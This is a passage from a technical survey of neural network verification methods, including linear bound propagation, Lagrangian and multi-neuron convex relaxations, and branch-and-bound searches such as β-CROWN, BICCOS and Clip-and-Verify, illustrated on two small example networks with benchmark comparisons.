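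For larger networks, LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the Python library behind α,β-CROWN, on 11 benchmark sets from the 2025 verification contest. Both tools used α-CROWN with 20 tuning steps. The table gives averages for five of the sets on an A100 GPU.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Output width, Luna / auto_LiRPA | Seconds, Luna / auto_LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 863.74 / 879.27 | 3.94 / 13.06 |
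| SafeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 18.82 / 18.82 | 2.27 / 8.38 |
| LinearizeNN, controllers | 203,000 | 4 | 43.44 / 48.35 | 4.95 / 11.92 |
| CIFAR-100, images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 4.23 / 4.23 | 13.32 / 25.37 |
| TLL, two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 293.12 / 303.24 | 14.45 / 21.22 |

The widths mostly agree, but Luna's are 10% narrower on LinearizeNN. Two programs that implement the same algorithm with the same settings can return different bounds because gradient descent may find different slopes. Widths in different rows aren't comparable because the networks' outputs have different scales.

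Much of Luna's speed advantage on small networks comes from start-up time, which was 0.53 seconds for Luna and about 4.8 seconds for auto_LiRPA. The gap on CIFAR-100 is too large for start-up time to explain. On CPUs alone, with a 300-second limit, Luna finished 170 of the 200 instances and auto_LiRPA finished 100. With a GPU, both finished every instance in all 11 sets, so α-CROWN is now practical on networks with millions of parameters.

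## Do constraints that span several neurons or layers give tighter bounds?

If a verifier encloses each neuron separately, it can't bring the upper bound below 3 on network A or below 4 on network B, however well it chooses its lines. To get lower, it needs constraints that involve several neurons, or that relate a neuron to its individual inputs rather than only to their weighted sum. Researchers in constraint programming tried this on small networks in 2013 and compared it with a solver that has one constraint per neuron.

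### One constraint per neuron or one for the network

Bartolini, Lombardi and colleagues introduced neuron constraints in 2011 so that a solver could use a trained network inside a larger optimisation problem. Each constraint represents one neuron's weighted sum and activation, and propagating these constraints amounts to running HC4 on the network's equations. This gives the tightest possible intervals for each neuron taken alone, but not for the whole network.

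Lombardi and Gualandi (2013), in *A New Propagator for Two-Layer Neural Networks in Empirical Model Learning*, illustrate the loss with a version of network A that uses tanh instead of ReLU and reverses the sign of one input. Separate neuron constraints give an upper bound of $2\tanh 2 \approx 1.928$. The paper reports a true maximum of about 1.515, which is slightly too low, because an input that makes both pre-activations equal to 1 produces $2\tanh 1 \approx 1.523$.

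Their alternative is a propagator (constraint programming's term for a contractor attached to one constraint) that covers a whole two-layer network. It uses a Lagrangian relaxation, which drops the equations between the inputs and the pre-activations and adds their violations to the objective instead. For output weights $v_j$ and activation $f$, and leaving out the output bias, the bound is

$$U(\lambda) = \max_{x,\,z}\; \sum_j v_j f(z_j) + \sum_j \lambda_j\,(w_j \cdot x + b_j - z_j),$$

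where $x$ ranges over the input box and each $z_j$ over its IBP interval. The numbers $\lambda_j$ are called multipliers. The added terms are zero wherever the equations hold, so $U(\lambda)$ is a valid upper bound for every choice of $\lambda$.

With $\lambda$ fixed, the problem separates into one small problem for each input and each hidden neuron. Each input takes the value at one end of its interval, depending on the sign of its total coefficient, and each $z_j$ takes the value in its own interval that maximises $v_j f(z_j) - \lambda_j z_j$. For $n$ inputs and $m$ hidden neurons, this takes on the order of $nm$ operations, the same as propagating every neuron constraint once.

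If all multipliers are zero, the bound is IBP's. The solver improves it with a subgradient method. It takes the maximising values $x^*$ and $z^*$, computes each equation's violation, and moves the multipliers against it:

$$s_j = w_j \cdot x^* + b_j - z_j^*, \qquad \lambda_j \leftarrow \lambda_j - \sigma s_j ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the step length. A pre-activation that is larger than $x^*$ would produce makes $s_j$ negative, so $\lambda_j$ rises and large values of $z_j$ become less attractive in the next step. Since $U$ is convex in $\lambda$, suitable step lengths lead towards the lowest bound. Plain subgradient steps tend to zigzag, so Lombardi and Gualandi average each direction with the previous one.

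Two steps of length $\tfrac14$ are enough for network A with ReLUs, if ties go to the upper end of an interval:

| $\lambda$ | Bound | $x^*$ | $z^*$ | Pre-activations at $x^*$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 4 | $(1, 1)$ | $(2, 2)$ | $(2, 0)$ | $(0, -2)$ |
| $(0, \tfrac12)$ | 4 | $(1, -1)$ | $(2, 2)$ | $(0, 2)$ | $(-2, 0)$ |
| $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | 3 | | | | |

No other multipliers give a bound below 3, because the relaxation in effect replaces each activation with the lowest concave curve above it. For a ReLU, that curve is the upper line of the triangle relaxation. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues note the same equivalence for a related Lagrangian method on deep ReLU networks in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020). On network B, setting every multiplier to $\tfrac12$ gives 4, the lowest bound this method can reach. A constraint on the whole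 network therefore does no better here than DeepPoly's single pass. With tanh it does much better. The best Lagrangian bound, 1.523, is exact because the concave curve coincides with tanh at $z = 1$, where both neurons lie at the maximum.

*A lagrangian propagator for artificial neural networks in constraint programming* (Lombardi and Gualandi, 2016) extends the method to tighten the input bounds too. With the multipliers fixed, the bound changes linearly with each input, so the solver can compute which values of that input still allow the required output. For network A at $T = 2.5$, this gives $x_1 \ge 0.5$, as does the linear bound $y \le x_1 + 2$.

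They also state that their propagator "does not subsume" the neuron constraints, so they always run both. One reason is that the solver reuses old multipliers to save time, and these may give a looser bound than multipliers of zero. Another is that the Lagrangian bounds on the inputs are not always tighter than those from the neuron constraints. On Network A, HC4 proves $y < 2.5$ in three rounds, while one Lagrangian bound of 3 does not.

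### Smaller search trees, mixed running times

The test problem was to assign jobs to a processor's cores. A core slows down when it overheats, by an amount that depends on its own jobs and its neighbours'. One small network per core predicts its efficiency, and the solver searches for an assignment that keeps the efficiencies high. Propagation can't change the order in which the search tries assignments, so any difference in the number of branches comes from the propagation.

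In 2013 Lombardi and Gualandi simulated six four-core platforms, using networks with five hidden neurons, and tried 100 sets of 16 jobs and 100 sets of 20 on each platform. The new propagator often reduced the number of branches, sometimes by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but took considerably longer at each node of the search. For each of the upper and lower bounds, the first call runs 100 subgradient steps and each later call runs 3. Each step takes about as much work as propagating all the neurons once.

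With 16 jobs, the extra work usually outweighed the savings from the smaller tree, and total time was somewhat longer. With 20 jobs, total time fell clearly on two platforms and slightly on a third. On two others, more instances were solved early on, but more timed out at the 60-second limit. On the last platform, the neuron constraints alone were considerably faster.

The 2016 experiment used a simulated 48-core Intel chip and networks with two hidden neurons. In each of the 200 instances, the solver reassigned only the 18 jobs on three randomly chosen cores. Running a few subgradient steps at every node of the search tree did not reduce total time, even where the tree was many times smaller. Lombardi and Gualandi therefore switched the propagator off after 18 calls along any path, so it ran only at the upper nodes, where a cut removes the largest part of the tree.

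With this limit, four-input networks needed 2 to 10 times fewer branches in the large majority of instances, and total time fell significantly. With three-input networks, the propagator often removed no more than the neuron constraints did. The neuron constraints already gave tight output bounds on the full input box for 28 of the 48 three-input networks, compared with 20 of the 48 four-input networks.

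Lombardi and Gualandi suspect that a network's weights determine whether it benefits, and they identify one case where it cannot. If, for each input, the product of its weight into a hidden neuron and that neuron's output weight has the same sign for all hidden neurons, then every neuron reaches its most favourable value at the same corner of the box, and neuron constraints are exact. In network A, the signs match for $x_1$ but not for $x_2$.

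These networks had at most five inputs and five hidden neurons, and the task was not robustness. The results still show that a constraint on the whole network can remove much more of the search space than separate constraints on each neuron, but that the time it takes may cancel out this advantage.

### Relaxing a neuron over all its inputs

The triangle relaxation uses only a neuron's weighted sum, not the individual inputs that produced it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* instead takes the convex hull (the smallest convex region) of all points $(x_1, \dots, x_n, h)$ with $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x + b)$ and $x$ in a box. At the input $(1,0)$ in network A, this region limits each neuron's output to 1, the true value, while the triangle allows 1.5.

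To write down the region, let $a_i$ be the end of input $i$'s interval that makes $w_i x_i$ smallest and $c_i$ the end that makes it largest. For a set $I$ of inputs, let $\ell(I)$ be the pre-activation when the inputs in $I$ are at $a_i$ and all others at $c_i$. Whenever $\ell(I) \ge 0$ and moving one more input $k$ to $a_k$ would make the pre-activation negative, the following bound holds:

$$h \;\le\; \sum_{i\in I} w_i (x_i - a_i) + \frac{\ell(I)}{c_k - a_k}\,(x_k - a_k).$$

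For an unstable neuron, these inequalities, together with the input box and the two lower bounds $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge w\cdot x + b$, describe the convex hull exactly.

For network A's first neuron, moving $x_1$ to its lower end makes the pre-activation 0, and moving $x_2$ as well makes it $-2$. Taking $I = \{1\}$ gives $h_1 \le 1 + x_1$, and $I = \{2\}$ gives $h_1 \le 1 + x_2$. With the same calculation for the second neuron,

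$$h_1 \le \min(1+x_1,\; 1+x_2), \qquad h_2 \le \min(1+x_1,\; 1-x_2).$$

Adding $1 + x_2$ and $1 - x_2$ gives $y \le 2$, which is exact.

Network B has two more neurons, with bounds $\min(1-x_1, 1-x_2)$ and $\min(1-x_1, 1+x_2)$. At the origin all four bounds equal 1, so the relaxation allows $y = 4$, which is no better than the triangle relaxation's bound.

A neuron with $d$ inputs can have up to $\lceil d/2\rceil\binom{d}{\lceil d/2\rceil}$ of these inequalities, which is about $5\times10^{30}$ for 100 inputs. Given a point that the current relaxation allows, the verifier can find the most violated inequality in time proportional to $d$, so it never lists them all.

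The paper presents two verifiers that use this step. OptC2V solves a linear program with triangle relaxations, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron, and repeats this three times. FastC2V runs DeepPoly, recovers the point where the bound is largest, replaces the upper lines that this point violates, and runs the backward pass again.

On network A, DeepPoly's bound $x_1 + 2$ has its maximum, 3, at $x_1 = 1$ for any $x_2$. If the verifier picks $(1,1)$, it replaces the second neuron's line with $1 - x_2$. The new bound is $\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 + 2$, whose maximum is still 3, at $(1,-1)$. At that point the first neuron's line violates $h_1 \le 1 + x_2$, and replacing that line with $1 + x_2$ lowers the bound to 2.

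The table shows how many of the correctly classified images, from a set of 1,000, each method proved robust. The upper limit is the number of correctly classified images on which an attack found no counterexample. For kPoly, which relaxes groups of neurons together, the table uses its developers' published results.

| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | kPoly | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
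| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | 182 | 269 | 223 | 384 | 369 | 820 |
| MNIST, 6 × 200 | 292 | 477 | 344 | 601 | 574 | 901 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

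FastC2V proved more images than the triangle linear program on six of the seven networks and was faster on all of them. On the 6 × 200 network, DeepPoly took 2.4 seconds per image, FastC2V 25, the triangle program 218 and OptC2V 403. On the fully connected networks, even the best method leaves a third or more of the potentially robust images unproved. One likely reason is that the relaxation assumes a box of inputs. This is usually accurate in the first layer, but later layers take other neurons' outputs as inputs, and the box ignores the dependence between them.

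### Relaxing several neurons together

A joint relaxation encloses the outputs of several neurons in one convex region, which excludes combinations that no input produces. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues introduced the first such method for neural networks, k-ReLU, in 2019. It considers up to $k$ unstable neurons of one layer at a time and is the basis for kPoly.

In network A, the pre-activations satisfy $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12(z + |z|)$, this gives

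$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) \;=\; \frac{z_1+z_2}{2} + \frac{|z_1|+|z_2|}{2} \;\le\; x_1 + 1 .$$

The resulting inequality is linear, so it also holds throughout the convex hull, and the joint relaxation therefore proves $y \le 2$.

For network B, the same argument applied to $-z_1$ and $-z_2$ bounds the sum of the other two neurons by $1 - x_1$. The two bounds add up to 2, which is again exact. Groups of two are thus enough for this network of four dependent neurons, but the choice of groups matters. If the verifier pairs each neuron with its opposite, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z_1)$, the bound remains 4. The hull of such a pair contains $(1,1)$, the midpoint of the outputs $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so each pair can still contribute 2 at the origin.

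| Method | Upper bound on network A | Upper bound on network B |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4 | 8 |
| Lagrangian bound for the whole network | 3 | 4 |
| Each neuron relaxed over all its inputs | 2 | 4 |
| Joint relaxation, $z_1$ grouped with $z_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| True maximum | 2 | 2 |

Larger groups quickly require much more computation. A group of $k$ unstable neurons has up to $2^k$ combinations of active and inactive states, and the hull must enclose the outputs for all of them. The number of possible groups also grows. Among 100 unstable neurons there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million groups of four, so a verifier has to select a few small groups.

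In *PRIMA*, Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) compute approximate hulls instead of exact ones and support any nonlinear activation. They report proofs for up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks and up to 34% more on tanh networks.

Grouping only unstable neurons can miss a dependence that involves a stable one. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give the example

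$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

on $[0,1]^2$. The network has one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU has nothing to group it with and falls back on the triangle, which gives an upper bound of 1.5. The true maximum is 1. A relaxation that also relates the unstable neuron to the layer's other pre-activation, $x_2$, finds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2$ and hence the exact bound.

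### Why relaxing one layer at a time cannot always be exact

A linear function has the same maximum on a set as on the set's convex hull. The output of a network with one hidden layer is a linear function of that layer's activations, so the joint convex hull of those activations always gives exact output bounds. With weaker relaxations or more layers, the bounds may no longer be exact.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, study which functions can be represented by a ReLU network on which a given relaxation is exact for every input box. For the triangle and DeepPoly relaxations, such a network exists for every convex or concave piecewise linear function of one variable. This includes $1 - |x|$, for which no network makes IBP exact. For joint relaxations, a network with a single hidden layer is enough for every piecewise linear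 function of one variable.

Single-neuron relaxations fail even on very simple functions of two or more variables. No finite ReLU network computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ in a way that makes the triangle relaxation exact on every box, even though the function never decreases in either input, so evaluating it at two corners gives its exact range. In this theorem, "single-neuron" means that the relaxation relates a ReLU's output only to its weighted sum. Relaxing the ReLU over all its inputs is exact here, because $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is a linear function of the inputs and a single ReLU.

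Mao and colleagues study the tightest possible layerwise relaxation, which takes the convex hull of each layer's full input-output relation, covering all its neurons jointly. They prove that its bounds can still be arbitrarily loose. For every input polytope with more than one point and every $T > 0$, some ReLU network has a true minimum at least $T$ above the computed lower bound, and another has a true maximum at least $T$ below the computed upper bound.

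The construction needs only one input. Let $x$ range over $[-1,1]$ and compute

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad y = 2\,|u_1 - 1| + 2\,|u_2 - \tfrac12| .$$

As $x$ increases, $(u_1, u_2)$ moves in a straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, then in another to $(2,1)$. On this path, $y$ is at least 1. The convex hull of the path is a triangle that contains $(1, \tfrac12)$, where $y = 0$. The relaxation of the later layers must cover every point of the triangle, so the lower bound is at most 0. Multiplying the output weights by $T$ increases the error to $T$.

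Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not remove this limit. Mao and colleagues prove that the same result holds even when the relaxation takes the exact hull of any fixed fraction of the network's layers, such as 99%. Their proof inserts layers between the part that bends the set and the part that computes $y$. These layers pass their inputs on unchanged, and so many are added that no group of layers includes enough of both parts. Only the hull of the whole network is always exact, and computing its highest output already answers the robustness query. The theorem extends to sigmoid and tanh. A verifier could delete these padding layers, however, so the result rules out a guarantee for all networks but doesn't show how much precision typical trained networks lose.

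A further theorem seems to favour joint relaxations strongly. For every network and every input polytope, there is an equivalent network on which the tightest layerwise relaxation gives exact bounds. The proof appends layers that clip the output to its true range $[l,u]$, so constructing them requires the answer in advance. Mao and colleagues contrast this with the impossibility result for single-neuron relaxations, but the two theorems set different standards. Baader and colleagues require exact bounds on every box, whereas this theorem concerns one chosen region. For one region, clipping makes even IBP exact, because

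$$u - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(u - l - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - l)\big)$$

has the IBP interval $[l,u]$ for any interval of $y$ that contains $[l,u]$. The example of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ is better evidence that joint relaxations can do more, since a joint relaxation of that network is exact on every box.

### Splitting a deep network into two-layer problems

Lagrangian methods can also divide a deep network into parts. Bunel and colleagues cut it between layers, so that each part contains one layer of activations and the affine layer after it. Neighbouring parts have separate copies of the pre-activations at the cut, and multipliers penalise any difference between the copies. The verifier can stop at any time with a valid bound, and a graphics processor can solve several hundred such problems at once. For the same multipliers, the bound is at least as tight as that of an earlier Lagrangian method for ReLU networks.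 But the method relaxes each ReLU to a triangle, so the best bounds remain 3 for network A and 4 for network B.

*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* combines this kind of decomposition with zonotopes to account for the dependence between neurons, which earlier Lagrangian methods ignored. The method divides a deep network into many two-layer networks. Bounding even one of these exactly is hard, so the method relaxes them too. The paper reports tighter bounds in less time than both linear programming and earlier Lagrangian methods.

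Networks A and B have only two layers, so the decomposition leaves each as a single problem. The diamond $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$ is a zonotope, and the exact maximum of the output over it is 2 for both networks. With more layers, solving every part exactly may still leave a gap, because the multipliers compare the copies at each cut through linear functions, which have the same maximum over a nonconvex set as over its convex hull.

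## How does branch-and-bound compare with branch-and-prune?

When a relaxation is too loose for a proof, a verifier can keep splitting the query into cases until a loose bound is enough to decide each one. Neural network verifiers do this with branch-and-bound, and interval solvers do it with branch-and-prune. The two searches have the same outline, but they differ in what they split and how much they shrink a case before splitting it.

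### The two searches step by step

JET, the interval solver by Tsao and Talbot, runs branch-and-prune on a list of boxes that starts with the input box:

1. Take a box from the list.
2. Contract it with forward-backward propagation (HC4), using the negated property. If nothing remains, discard the box.
3. Run the network on the box's midpoint. If the output violates the property, return "sat".
4. If no interval is wider than a chosen minimum, set the box aside as undecided.
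5. Otherwise, bisect the widest input interval and put both halves on the list.
6. When the list is empty, return "unsat" if no box is undecided and "unknown" if any is.

The solver bisects only inputs because they determine the values of all the neurons.

Branch-and-bound on a ReLU network works through a list of subproblems. Each consists of the input box and the states, active or inactive, that the search has fixed for some neurons:

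1. Take a subproblem from the list.
2. Compute a linear bound on the output. If the bound proves the property, discard the subproblem.
3. Otherwise, pick an unstable neuron and create two subproblems, one where its pre-activation is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. Some verifiers bisect an input instead.
4. When the list is empty, return "unsat".

Splitting neurons is complete because it must end after at most $2^N$ cases, where $N$ is the number of unstable neurons. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear on the remaining inputs, so a linear program can find the highest output exactly, which either proves the case or produces a counterexample.

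Bisecting inputs has no such limit on the number of cases, and whether it ends depends on the margin between the highest output and the threshold. If the highest output is below the threshold, the excess in the bounds eventually becomes smaller than the margin and every box passes. If some input gives an output above the threshold, so do all inputs close enough to it, and the search eventually tests a midpoint among them. But if the highest output equals the threshold, the search may never end. Network B reaches $y = 2$ only on the edges of the square, where no midpoint lies, so for the property $y < 2$ the search neither finds a counterexample nor proves that there is none.

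The minimum width makes the search stop in such cases, but the solver then returns "unknown", even for some true properties. JET's experiments used a minimum of $10^{-6}$. On network B, HC4 cannot shrink a square box of width $w$ in the corner at $(1,1)$ unless $T - 2$ is greater than $w$, so the solver would return "unknown" for the true property $y < 2.0000001$. The user can run the search again with a smaller minimum, but the number of boxes usually becomes too large long before they reach the minimum width. Bisecting an interval of width 2 down to $10^{-6}$ takes 21 steps, so a box can lie 105 levels deep in the search tree with five inputs and 16,464 levels deep with 784.

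### Network B, case by case

The linear bound on network B is 4, which doesn't prove $y < 2.5$. Fixing the signs of $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ leaves four cases, and the output is linear in each:

| $x_1+x_2$ | $x_1-x_2$ | Output | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | at least 0 | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| at least 0 | at most 0 | $2x_2$ | 2 |
| at most 0 | at least 0 | $-2x_2$ | 2 |
| at most 0 | at most 0 | $-2x_1$ | 2 |

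These four cases prove $y < T$ for every $T$ above 2. The proof requires fixing both signs. With only $x_1+x_2 \ge 0$ fixed, the upper bound is $x_1 + x_2 + 2$, which still reaches 4, so the first split seems not to improve the bound.

IBP with bisected inputs needs many more pieces. If we divide the square into an $n \times n$ grid, the cell in the corner at $(1,1)$ is $2/n$ wide. Its four neurons have upper bounds of 2, 0, $2/n$ and $2/n$, which add up to $2 + 4/n$, and no other cell has a higher bound. An $8 \times 8$ grid gives a bound of exactly 2.5, which narrowly fails to prove the property, while a $9 \times 9$ grid gives 2.44 and proves it with 81 boxes. For $T = 2.01$, the grid must have 401 cells on each side, or 160,801 boxes.

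The table compares the grid with searches that split only the pieces they can't yet prove. It counts the pieces that remain at the end for $T = 2.5$. The input searches bisect the widest input, or $x_1$ if there is a tie.

| Search on network B | Pieces |
|---|---|
| IBP on a uniform grid | 81 |
| IBP, bisecting only unproved boxes | 44 |
| Branch-and-prune with HC4 | 16 |
| Linear bounds, bisecting inputs | 16 |
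| Linear bounds, fixing the two signs | 4 |

HC4 can't shrink the original square, but it discards every box after at most three bisections of $x_1$ and two of $x_2$. The neurons' upper bounds are then low enough for HC4 to derive requirements that no input in the box can meet. The sign splits would also help HC4, because each of the four cases has only two neurons that can be positive, as in network A. HC4 proves each case in three rounds.

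The count of four cases assumes the verifier uses the fact that the inputs to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$ have opposite signs. If it records each split only on the neuron it splits, the other neuron in the pair keeps the interval $[-2,2]$ and must also be split. Splitting the neurons in the order the formula lists them then takes ten cases.

### Inputs or neurons

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) chooses between splitting a neuron and splitting an input by estimating how much each would tighten the output bound. It expresses the gap between the upper and lower linear bounds on the output as a sum of contributions, one from each relaxed neuron. Splitting a neuron reduces that neuron's contribution, while halving an input's range reduces every neuron's contribution a little.

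In a ReLU network, fixing an unstable neuron's state removes its whole contribution to the gap. If 100 neurons contribute equally, splitting one neuron removes 1% of the gap. If all $d$ inputs account for equal shares of each neuron's interval, halving one input's range shortens every interval by a fraction $1/(2d)$, and the relaxation errors shrink by about the same fraction. That is 10% for five inputs but only 0.06% for 784.

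Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs, such as those for collision avoidance or control. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 hidden neurons but only five inputs. With 784 inputs, an input split would remove more of the gap than a neuron split only if more than about 1,570 neurons contributed equally. In practice the contributions are uneven, so splitting the best neuron removes more than splitting an average one, which further favours neuron splitting.

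### How β-CROWN enforces a split

A linear bound normally takes its maximum over the whole input box, including points that a split has excluded. β-CROWN accounts for the split with a multiplier. In the branch of network B where $x_1+x_2 \ge 0$, adding $\beta(x_1+x_2)$ with $\beta \ge 0$ to an upper bound never makes it invalid, because the added term is never negative there. For the neuron with pre-activation $-x_1-x_2$, this gives

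$$-x_1-x_2 \;\le\; (\beta-1)(x_1+x_2) \;\le\; 2\,|\beta-1| .$$

Without the multiplier the bound is 2. With $\beta = 1$ it is 0, which proves the neuron inactive.

The verifier inserts one such term for each split neuron during the backward pass. Every non-negative value of the multiplier $\beta$ gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune the multipliers together with α-CROWN's slopes. It can process many subproblems at once on a graphics processor, without a linear programming solver.

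In practice, verifiers tune the multipliers only for the output. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuning them for every hidden neuron would take more time than the tighter bounds save, so existing implementations reuse the hidden neurons' intervals computed at the start of the search. On network B, such a verifier would need the ten cases.

Even so, splitting achieves more than the joint relaxations of the previous section. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) lists results on seven image classifiers for PRIMA, which uses joint relaxations, and β-CROWN, which uses splitting. On the MNIST network, PRIMA proved 44.5% of the images robust, averaging 135.9 seconds per image, and β-CROWN proved 71.0%, averaging 3.5 seconds. At most 76.5% could be robust, because attacks succeeded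 on the rest. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, PRIMA proved 38.0% and β-CROWN 47.5%, out of a possible 65.0%. PRIMA's results come from an earlier publication, so the times are only roughly comparable.

### What BICCOS learns from finished branches

β-CROWN forgets a branch once it has proved it. BICCOS, the method that Zhou, Brix and colleagues introduce, turns each proved branch into a constraint for the rest of the search. Let $s_i$ be 1 if neuron $i$ is active and 0 if it is inactive. Suppose the search has proved a branch in which the neurons in a set $P$ are active and those in a set $Q$ are inactive. No counterexample can have that combination of states, so every counterexample satisfies

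$$\sum_{i\in P} s_i - \sum_{i\in Q} s_i \;\le\; |P| - 1 .$$

Such an inequality is called a cut. For example, if the proved branch has neurons 1 and 3 inactive, the cut is $s_1 + s_3 \ge 1$. The linear relaxation lets each $s_i$ take any value from 0 to 1, so a cut can tighten the bound even in subproblems where the search has not split these neurons.

In an ordinary search tree, though, the cut is useless in this form, because every other branch already differs from the proved one in at least one split and therefore satisfies the cut. In the example, the branch with neuron 1 active satisfies it because $s_1 = 1$.

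BICCOS therefore shortens the cuts. It scores each split in a proved branch by how much it improved the bound, drops the least useful splits whose multipliers are zero, and tries to prove the branch again without them. If the proof still succeeds, the shorter cut excludes more combinations, and BICCOS tries to shorten it again. It also explores shallow branches first, because these give cuts with fewer splits, and can begin with several small search trees that share their cuts.

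An earlier method, GCP-CROWN, took its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, which failed to produce useful cuts in time for networks with 14 to 32 million parameters. BICCOS doesn't need such a solver. It proved 125 properties on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and 140 on TinyImageNet, compared with 119 and 135 for β-CROWN. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, it proved 54.5% of images, up from 47.5%.

Zhou, Brix and colleagues' own measurements don't support their claim that much of this last gain comes from the several search trees. The share was 52.0% without the extra trees and 52.5% with them. It reached 54.5% only in an automatic configuration that can also add cuts from the mixed-integer solver. When Zhou, Chavez and colleagues reran BICCOS for their own comparison, it proved 121 properties on CIFAR-100, 138 on TinyImageNet and 51.0% of the images on that CIFAR-10 network. BICCOS still beat β-CROWN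 each time, but by about half the earlier margin.

### Splitting functions other than ReLU

Zero is the natural place to split a ReLU because the function is linear on each side. GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and co-workers published in 2025, extends branch-and-bound to other nonlinear functions. A split at a point $s$ creates one subproblem with $z \le s$ and one with $z \ge s$, and the verifier computes new linear bounds on the function for each.

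Splitting a smooth function doesn't make either side linear, but lines fit each side much more closely. Two parallel lines around $z^2$ must be 1 apart on $[-1,1]$, but only $\tfrac14$ apart on each half after a split at 0. The error shrinks with the square of the interval's width, so a few splits per neuron may be enough. But no finite number of splits removes the error entirely, so the limit of $2^N$ cases no longer applies. The search is certain to end only if the property holds with some margin, as when it bisects inputs.

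GenBaB's vision transformer benchmark uses a network with about 76,000 parameters and 3,072 inputs. The network includes softmax, a function that turns scores into weights that sum to 1, so a ReLU verifier could not handle it. α,β-CROWN proved 59% of the properties, in 22 seconds each on average. No attack found a counterexample to the other 41%, so they remain open even though the network is small by current standards.

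### Contraction inside branch-and-bound

A branch-and-bound verifier traditionally checks only whether a subproblem's bound proves the property. If it doesn't, the verifier splits the whole subproblem, including any part where the bound would have been enough. An interval solver that uses branch-and-prune removes that part before splitting. In recent years, verifiers have adopted this step too.

INVPROP, which Kotha, Brix and co-workers introduced in 2023, bounds the set of inputs for which a ReLU network's output satisfies a given constraint. The INVPROP paper is one of two studies that Tsao and Talbot cite for using output constraints to tighten the neurons' bounds.

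In Network A, the linear bound implies that any counterexample to $y < 2.5$ must have $x_1 \ge 0.5$. On those inputs, the lower bound on $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ rises from $-2$ to $-0.5$. HC4 raises it to 0.5 because it applies the requirement $h_1 + h_2 \ge 2.5$ directly to the sum. INVPROP and HC4 both work backward from the output, but INVPROP relaxes the network with linear functions, so it can retain relations between inputs that HC4's intervals lose. INVPROP also describes the inputs with a union of convex sets, while HC4 returns a single box.

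### How Clip-and-Verify works

Clip-and-Verify builds contraction into the search itself, as part of α,β-CROWN. When the search splits inputs, it works like this:

1. Compute linear bounds for a box. If they prove the property, discard the box.
2. Otherwise, keep the linear bound on the output as a constraint. A counterexample can lie only where this bound fails to prove the property.
3. Bisect the box and pass the constraint to both halves.
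4. Shrink each half to the smallest box that contains all its points satisfying the constraint. If no point does, discard the half.
5. When bounding a half in the next round, use the constraint again to tighten the intervals of selected unstable neurons.

Step 4 is "relaxed clipping". For a constraint $a \cdot x + c \le 0$ and an input with $a_i > 0$, the new upper bound is

$$x_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{a_i}\Big(-c - \sum_{j\neq i}\,\min_{x_j\in X_j} a_j x_j\Big),$$

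and if $a_i$ is negative, the same expression is a lower bound. This is exactly HC4's backward rule for a weighted sum. HC4 applies the rule to each neuron's equation and works back one layer at a time, whereas relaxed clipping applies it once, to a single inequality that summarises the whole network. That inequality has already cancelled contributions from different paths, which HC4 can't do, but it also includes the errors of the neurons' relaxations. In addition, HC4 repeats its sweeps until little changes, while clipping makes one pass per round of the search.

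On network B at $T = 2.5$, clipping reduces the 16 boxes of the input search to four. In the quadrant $[0,1]\times[0,1]$, the linear bound is $x_1 + x_2 + 1$, so a counterexample needs $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5$ and must lie in $[0.5,1]\times[0.5,1]$. In that smaller box the bound is $x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$, which leaves only the point $(1,1)$, where $y = 2$. The other quadrants follow by symmetry. When $T$ is close to 2, each clip moves the lower ends by only $T-2$, so clipping converges as slowly as HC4.

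Step 5 is "complete clipping". It keeps the constraint itself instead of the box around it, and so finds the exact maximum of a neuron's linear bound over the points that satisfy it:

$$\max_{\substack{x\in X\\ g\cdot x+h\le 0}} (a\cdot x + c) \;=\; \min_{\beta\ge 0}\;\max_{x\in X}\;\big[\,a\cdot x + c - \beta\,(g\cdot x+h)\,\big].$$

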